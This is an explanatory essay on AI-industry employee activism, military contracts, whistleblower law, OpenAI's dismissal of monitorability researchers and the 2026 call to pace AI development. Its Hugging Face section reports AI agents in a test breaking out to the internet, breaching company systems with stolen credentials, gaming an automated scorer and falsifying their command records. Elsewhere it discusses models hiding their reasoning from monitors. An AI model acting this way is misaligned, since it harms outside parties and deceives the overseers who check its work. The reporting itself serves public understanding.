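### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2024, Microsoft employees founded No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service, to oppose its contracts with Israel. In 2025, members protested during the livestream of Microsoft's fiftieth anniversary and at Build, its developer conference. The company dismissed five employees in connection with the protests, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*.

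Microsoft (2025) gave its first full answer in May 2025, citing concerns from employees and the public. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's government did on clouds supplied by other companies. It also confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry. According to AP, Microsoft had not publicly acknowledged selling such services to the Israeli military during the war before.

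On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The system could record millions of calls a day. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, although it was unclear how much of this belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and within nine days of the report the company had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

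On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore disabled a defence ministry unit's subscriptions to specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not publish a list of the services. It continued the rest of its work for Israel, including cybersecurity and licences for Windows and Office.

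Press reporting clearly played a large part in this. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had known things Microsoft could not find out without reading its customer's data, which it refused to do. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) notes that AP had also investigated the military's use of Azure earlier that year. No Azure for Apartheid credits its own "sustained pressure campaign", according to The Canary, a left-wing British website that supports the group's cause.

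The order of events suggests that The Guardian's reporting was the immediate cause of the partial cut-off. Months of protest had led to a review that cleared Microsoft, whereas the cut-off came seven weeks after the newspaper published its findings. However, employees had helped to bring about the first review, and without their pressure Microsoft might have treated the article as only a public relations problem. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, argues in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that Microsoft was also alarmed because storing the data in Europe exposed it to action under European Union law. The same article blames the failure of the first review partly on employees in Israel who disclosed the least despite knowing the most.

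Microsoft's decision has lasted longer than Google's critics might have expected. The company's final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, left the findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised to check national security contracts more closely before signing them and to review them regularly afterwards, and described a new channel for employees to report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft Israel, had left in May. Microsoft praised his record when it announced that he was stepping down, while Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* linked his exit to an investigation into the subsidiary's work for the defence ministry. The National (2026) reported that No Azure for Apartheid accused Microsoft of trying to sweep its actions under the rug.

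The effect on Unit 8200 was probably much smaller. The unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and sources told The Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's cloud, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon and the Israeli military did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Other parts of the Israeli defence establishment have also moved much of their computing to Amazon and Google, the two Nimbus contractors.

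### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, a frontier AI company that was already supplying the Pentagon, adopted limits like those protesters had been seeking. It refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. It argued that the models were not yet reliable enough to be used in such weapons without harming Americans. The Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that discourages others from doing business with it.

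The Pentagon wanted other companies to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. In late February, current employees of Google and OpenAI began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged the leaders of both companies to refuse those two uses, domestic surveillance and killing without human oversight. The signers believed officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

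Companies can have thresholds of the kind Granovetter described. The leaders of Google and OpenAI, for example, might each refuse the Pentagon only if they expected the other to refuse. They can learn from a public letter what their rival's staff want, but not what its chief executive will sign.

The letter had about 175 signatures from Google employees and nearly 50 from OpenAI employees in an early count by The Decoder. By 28 February it had 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, and TechRadar later reported a total of almost a thousand. More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini, its main AI model. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) reported that some employees of both companies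 filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its court case against the government, signing in a personal capacity.

The leaders of the two companies did not act together. OpenAI agreed a contract with the Pentagon, which at least two of its researchers publicly criticised. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, of lying about the deal. Altman responded, apparently with Amodei in mind, that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the contract allows autonomous "kill chains" (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it), a use Anthropic had refused.

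### Google's classified agreement

Google was also negotiating when, on 27 April 2026, more than 600 of its employees asked Pichai to keep the company's AI out of all classified military work. The signers came from DeepMind, the cloud business and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their statement that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

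Their main objection was a practical one, that Google would have no way to monitor what the Pentagon did with its models on classified networks, which are often "air-gapped", meaning that they have no connection to outside systems. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* explains that the company would have to take the Pentagon's word that it was not using the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Even on its own commercial servers, Microsoft failed to discover what Unit 8200 was storing until journalists found sources who knew. A supplier would know less about what happened on an air-gapped network, and a source who spoke to a journalist could go to prison.

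Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* noted that reports of an agreement between Google and the Pentagon appeared while the letter was still in the news. The next day Walker, by then president of global affairs, defended the agreement to staff. *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the agreement allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". If that wording is accurate, the law is the main limit on what the Pentagon may do with Google's AI. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about whether to accept limits beyond the law.

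Google gave way two months after the Maven letter became public in 2018, but in 2026 it took only about a day to defend its decision. The 2026 signers were more senior than most petitioners and wrote before the company had committed itself, which should have helped them. But there were only about an eighth as many of them as in 2018, and they could no longer appeal to a published promise. Maven had also been a pilot project for a company that mostly avoided military work, whereas refusing in 2026 would have left Google facing a government that had just punished Anthropic for doing so.

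### The case for military work and the case against it

Supporters of military AI believe that rival states will build it anyway. In 2018 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, compared the importance of adopting AI first to that of nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Hassabis and Manyika made a milder version of the argument when they wrote that democracies should lead. If supporters are right, an engineer in California who refuses to help weakens democratic armed forces without restraining undemocratic ones.

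Altman's reply to Amodei implies that elected governments, acting within the law, have a better claim to set military policy than the executives or employees of a private company. Protesters can answer that nobody is obliged to sell a government everything it may lawfully buy. But Altman's argument has some force against a company that becomes so important to the armed forces that its terms of service amount to national policy.

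Google's executives also claimed in 2018 that Maven would save lives. Better analysis of drone footage might help an operator distinguish fighters from civilians. It might also allow an army to attack many more targets with the same staff, as disturbing evidence from Gaza suggests. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that some personnel spent about 20 seconds checking each target. Israel's military disputes this account and says that its systems assist analysts who make the decisions. A requirement for human oversight, such as the one in "We Will Not Be Divided", would not rule out a 20-second check.

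Protesters have also rejected the distinction between weapons and support. The Maven signers argued that a tool for tracking vehicles could help launch an attack. A DeepMind employee quoted in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* objected even to administrative uses, saying they make what Israel is doing in Gaza "cheaper, faster and more efficient". Applied consistently, that argument would rule out the cybersecurity and translation services that Microsoft still provides, and perhaps its word processing software. Many employees who want a ban on autonomous weapons would not go that far.

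The hardest objection for the protesters to answer is that another company will take the contract. The Pentagon found another vendor for Maven, Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move to Amazon, and OpenAI made a deal when Anthropic would not. The Maven signers had anticipated this objection and wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology. That is a good reason for Google to refuse, but it does not stop the work. Organising across companies was a more promising answer, though the 2026 letter covered only two companies and stopped neither from making a deal. Even Anthropic accepted some military work, and its model was already running inside Maven when the company fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

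## What protects employees who warn the public?

An employee who believes an AI company is taking dangerous risks can tell a manager, a regulator, an outside expert or a journalist. American law protects only some of these conversations. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its contracts to stop former employees from criticising it to anyone.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which they earn, or "vest", over several years. It asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good, but anyone who refused to sign could lose all of theirs. OpenAI could also exclude them from the occasional sales at which staff turned equity into cash, and equity in a private company is hard to sell any other way.

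Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024. According to Transformer, he wrote that he was "losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. He said this was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

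Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Kokotajlo therefore no longer risked losing his equity, but he could not have known this would happen when he refused to sign.

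OpenAI whistleblowers later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists their allegations that the contracts made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC and required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities. The contracts also allegedly made employees give up the money that Congress offers people who report such violations. The firm believes fear of these terms persists at OpenAI, although the company says it has dealt with them.

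### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who were still at OpenAI. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and stop withholding vested pay as a punishment for it;
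- set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried the signers were "not yet regulated" (quoted by LawAI). For example, a factory that dumps poison in a river is breaking the law, so an employee who reports it can usually invoke a statute. But a company that cut its safety tests from a month to a week before releasing a model in 2024 would probably have broken no law.

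The request for an anonymous channel also addressed a recent failure. When investigators reviewed Altman's conduct after his dismissal, employees had no way to give them information confidentially, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer.

Critics objected that the signers disclosed few specifics. The letter mentioned risks ranging from inequality to human extinction, but it did not identify a single model, failed test or bad decision, so readers had to trust the signers' judgement. Kokotajlo did give The New York Times one example, saying that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India with an unreleased OpenAI model before a joint safety board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

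The signers had a reasonable excuse for not saying more, since doing so could have exposed them to a lawsuit under the confidentiality agreements they criticised. But this excuse does not help readers judge how serious the risks were. An independent organisation of the kind they requested could have checked the details without publishing them.

Companies have better reasons to resist the fourth request. It would let each employee decide when other channels had failed. Some confidential information about risks, such as a method for bypassing a model's safeguards, is also dangerous in itself. Managers might stop sharing test results with safety staff if any of them could publish the results without consequences. OpenAI replied to the letter by pointing to its existing channels, including an anonymous hotline.

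### What the law covers

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. To challenge a dismissal, an employee has to find a specific law that the employer broke. No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the Whistleblower Protection Act lets government employees report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but the laws for private companies mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing.

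Federal law protects employees from retaliation for reporting securities fraud. An OpenAI researcher who told the SEC that the company had lied to investors about a model's safety would be covered, but one who told the SEC only that the model was dangerous would not. A 2016 federal law also protects employees who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect employees who disclose them to a journalist.

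According to Sayidali and colleagues, most US states protect only reports of illegal conduct, and New York is the exception. Google DeepMind's London staff may be better protected than many of their American colleagues, because British law has long protected employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a danger to someone's health or safety in the public interest, even if no one has broken a law.

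Legislators have since written rules specifically for AI. The table compares California's SB 53, the main federal proposal and the European Union's protections.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union's whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
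| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work |
| What they may disclose | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions |
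| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act | The employer or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
| Remedy | Court orders to stop the retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Compensation and temporary relief under national law |

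SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this high threshold, but employees can also report violations of SB 53 when the danger falls below it. Since the law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, an employee can report a company for breaking its own published rules.

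The definition of a covered employee is narrow. It probably includes a safety researcher but not a contractor or a marketing manager who notices a false safety claim. The marketing manager could rely on California's general whistleblower law, but only if they reasonably believed the company was breaking some law. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on the company's response to each report.

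SB 53 also shifts part of the burden of proof from employees to the company. An employee must first show that their warning probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons if the employee had said nothing.

### The federal proposal

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would protect more people and cover smaller dangers. Whistleblowers would only need to reasonably believe that they are reporting a security lapse or violation, without having to prove it. Luskin also makes this point in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, and proposes extending the bill to violations of a company's internal safety rules.

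A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, the whistleblower could sue in federal court and ask for a jury trial. No contract, including a private arbitration agreement, could waive these rights. That rule would have stopped OpenAI from using its exit agreements to block a report to Congress. But the bill would not have protected a former employee who criticised the company in a newspaper, because it does not list journalists among those who may receive a disclosure.

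The bill requires a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not just a danger. Suppose an employee warns Congress that a model can escape its test environment. The company could argue that it knew about the problem and was responding properly. The employee would then have to show reasonable grounds for believing the response was inadequate, which may be difficult if another team handled it.

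The bill has moved slowly through Congress. It went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced in May 2025, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no further action by 5 June 2026. Later that month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

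If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has had sponsors from both parties, so the change of control will not necessarily hurt it.

Another federal proposal, a package of AI bills, could affect the protections that California already has. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to the office of a lawmaker who helped write the package. An early draft contained its own whistleblower protections. Whether employees gained or lost would depend on whether Congress kept those protections when it displaced the state laws.

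### Protection in the European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, to which the AI Act has been added. This protection still seems limited to illegal conduct, a restriction the "Right to Warn" signers complained about, but the AI Act makes more conduct illegal. Companies that supply the most capable general models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. An employee who reasonably suspects that a company is neglecting these duties can therefore report it, even if nothing has yet gone wrong.

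The directive also protects some people who go to the press. They must generally have reported the problem to a public authority first and received no adequate response, usually within three months. They can go straight to the public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or that an authority would fail to act or would expose them to retaliation. If an employer then punishes them, it must prove it had a different and justified reason.

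The European Commission's AI Office accepts reports through an online channel. A researcher in San Francisco could use it to report a model sold in Paris, but would probably have to rely on American law for protection if the company fired them for doing so.

### Where employees can get help

Employees who are worried about a test result may not know whether it is serious, whether it is illegal or whom they can safely tell. Karl Koch, who co-wrote the Tech Policy Press article on Congress, founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which helps with these questions. Its Third Opinion service lets AI company insiders put questions to independent experts anonymously, and advises them to leave out confidential information. The initiative also helps insiders find lawyers and presses AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies.

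Psst, an American non-profit, gives technology workers an encrypted "digital safe" where they can leave an account of what they have seen. Its lawyers can look for other accounts of the same problem and help the writers come forward together. This addresses the difficulty that Granovetter's model describes, since nobody has to go first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists Psst and The Signals Network, another group that supports whistleblowers, among 22 organisations backing the federal bill.

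These services can help an employee avoid mistakes, but they cannot create legal rights. Conversations with a lawyer are usually privileged, so a court cannot normally force either person to reveal them, but conversations with a technical expert usually lack this protection. An employee who sends an expert confidential information by mistake might still lose their job.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

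OpenAI's dismissal of the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang shows how hard it is to apply these rules. All three wanted the company to keep its models "monitorable". Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. The researchers feared that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning in a form people could not read.

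*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened. In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI channel with roughly two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sending it to him.

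Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities and was investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks, and Balesni says that its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety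 Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information and said that the article had harmed their work on monitorability. They said they had followed the company's norms at the time, and that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was still writing the rules while they worked on it. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in embedded evaluators, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

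OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) quoted in full. They said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and committed "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. They also agreed that keeping models monitorable required the whole industry to commit to it. According to KJZZ, the company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once.

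### What remains in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether the researchers' contacts with outsiders were authorised. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him only a verbal explanation, without details, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. METR declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

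Wang's case is different. She said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. She said the executive's emails appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive one by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, but the newspaper did not report what the problem was.

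She also said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They are a sensible precaution against hackers, but they also destroy evidence that might have cleared him or supported the company's case. After the Journal's report, OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but published no details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

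Several facts fit either account. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI tolerated a good deal of public criticism, though it may later have stopped doing so. OpenAI also fired three prominent advocates of monitorability at the same hour, apparently for different conduct. That seems suspicious, but anyone investigating a leak about monitorability would naturally have started with employees who worked on it and discussed it with outsiders. According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. That record is a reason to ask for the company's evidence, but it does not show what the three did.

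As of early December, no court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published a finding on the dismissals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he blamed on an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is about the attack, but it might reveal internal records relevant to the dismissals.

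### Which law would apply

The federal AI bill would protect the three researchers only if Congress passed it and made it apply to past events. The EU directive is also unlikely to apply unless one of them worked under the law of a member state. If OpenAI employed them in California, where it has its headquarters, SB 53 looks like the most relevant of the laws written for AI.

All three could plausibly claim to be covered employees. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of a serious incident, and Wang had helped lead a programme that assessed whether models were safe. They had also raised concerns with people who had authority over them, and SB 53 can protect such internal reports as well as reports to the government. To be protected, they would need reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific danger from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI might reply that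 a model with less readable reasoning is a research problem and not a specific danger to the public. The researchers could point to the Hugging Face attack, where investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out what happened.

They would then have to show that these warnings contributed to their dismissal. If they succeeded, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence to justify firing them, and could no longer simply cite a breach of trust. The company would have a good defence if it could show that it had dismissed other employees for similar conduct when they had raised no safety concerns.

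The conversations with METR and Greenblatt are harder to protect. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may disclose information. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak purely for what he told METR, his best argument might be that he was doing his job, but an at-will employer can dismiss someone for that. This gap will matter more as companies bring embedded evaluators into their offices and ask staff to speak freely to them. Some of what the three did together might count as protected concerted activity under federal labour law, although that law was not written with AI risks in mind.

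Even an employee whose warning the law clearly protects can struggle to prove why they were fired. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues comment that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A former xAI engineer is trying to prove it in a California court. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

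## What did the 2026 call to pace AI development change?

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to help create ways to slow AI development, in case the world needs them. They called this "pacing", meaning deliberate control over the speed of frontier development. By December, Anthropic had given a team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI had signed contracts for a weaker arrangement. No company or country appears to have agreed to slow down alongside its rivals.

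### The breach at Hugging Face

A week earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had made the unreleased model less likely to refuse such tasks. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test.

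They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's production systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writes that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second victim.

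The newsletter Platformer reported that a later investigation found the agents had already worked out how to derive the answers, and that they acted on a belief about how an automated scorer would check their transcripts. Most people had at first assumed that the agents were trying to get the answers. The agents had also falsified records of the commands they ran. The July signers could not have known any of this, but by September the incident looked more troubling.

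Many AI safety researchers had long predicted something like the Hugging Face incident. Sam Altman called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused training. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that he did not say whether the pause covered every model or only the one involved.

### What the signers asked for

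Pacing the Frontier says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The employees who signed it feared that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They thought that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to back international work on tools, both technical and for governance, that would let people control the speed of automated AI development at the frontier.

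The 2026 call is a request to prepare for a slowdown. Pause campaigners ask developers to stop some work now, whereas nobody who signed in July promised to slow anything. Some coverage missed this difference, including the headline of Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signers and that "they don't want a pause".

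The call's cautious wording attracted people who disagreed with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race if it is to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the organisers got so many signatures by choosing "pace" over "pause" and leaving out explicit mention of extinction.

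The signers did not specify the tools. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, suggested three in a post that Astral Codex Ten reprinted: a treaty that both the United States and China would want to sign, serious talks between them, and technology to check that each side complies. If the two countries agreed to ban training models above a certain size until safety tests improved, for example, each would need a way to detect larger training runs in the other's data centres. Inspectors already do comparable work under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

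How much such tools could achieve depends on what the companies want. Suppose two companies each value both slowing down at 3, both racing at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios describes the situation, and the companies would need someone to enforce a slowdown. If racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a dangerous model also threatens its developer, each company prefers to slow down as long as the other does. They would then mostly need to know and verify each other's intentions.

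Hashim described the second situation. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed partly to create "common knowledge" that the industry might need to coordinate.

### Organisers, signatures and headcounts

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement. Before the statement was published, Bloomberg found out that it was circulating. *AI's race to the future faces a new question*, Business Report's summary of the Bloomberg story, noted that nobody yet knew how many people would sign.

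akrolsmir's copy of the list has 1,134 names on the first day. There were 1,224 the next day and more than 1,290 by 30 July, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. About 86 per cent of those people were therefore on the list on the first day, which suggests that the organisers collected most of the names in private, as Granovetter's model would recommend.

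The organisers knew more about the signers than they published. They listed an employer even for anonymous signers. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers chose to display his pseudonym. Outsiders can check a named researcher against a public profile but have to trust the organisers about signers whose names were withheld.

The table combines akrolsmir's figures with a slightly later count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz published. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

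| Company | Signers on akrolsmir's list | Signers in Trask's count | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 10,219 (listed as Google/DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The percentages are rough. The Google signers include people from outside DeepMind, such as in the cloud business, so the share at DeepMind itself is probably lower than 1.9 per cent. LinkedIn's staff counts may also be too high, since they rely on what people put in their profiles. An estimate from March put OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together at more than 11,000 people, whereas Trask's figures for the first three add up to 26,259. On the lower estimate, about a tenth of staff signed, rather than 4 per cent. Anthropic supplied nearly half of the signatures,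 although it is the smallest of the three on LinkedIn.

### When executives sign too

The first 12 people on the list were all founders, chief officers or vice presidents. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Five of Anthropic's seven co-founders signed. Altman did not sign, and Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had not signed when Astral Codex Ten checked.

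OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement on the day it appeared. Anthropic pointed to its research on recursive self-improvement from the previous month. OpenAI said that AI might someday advance so quickly that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

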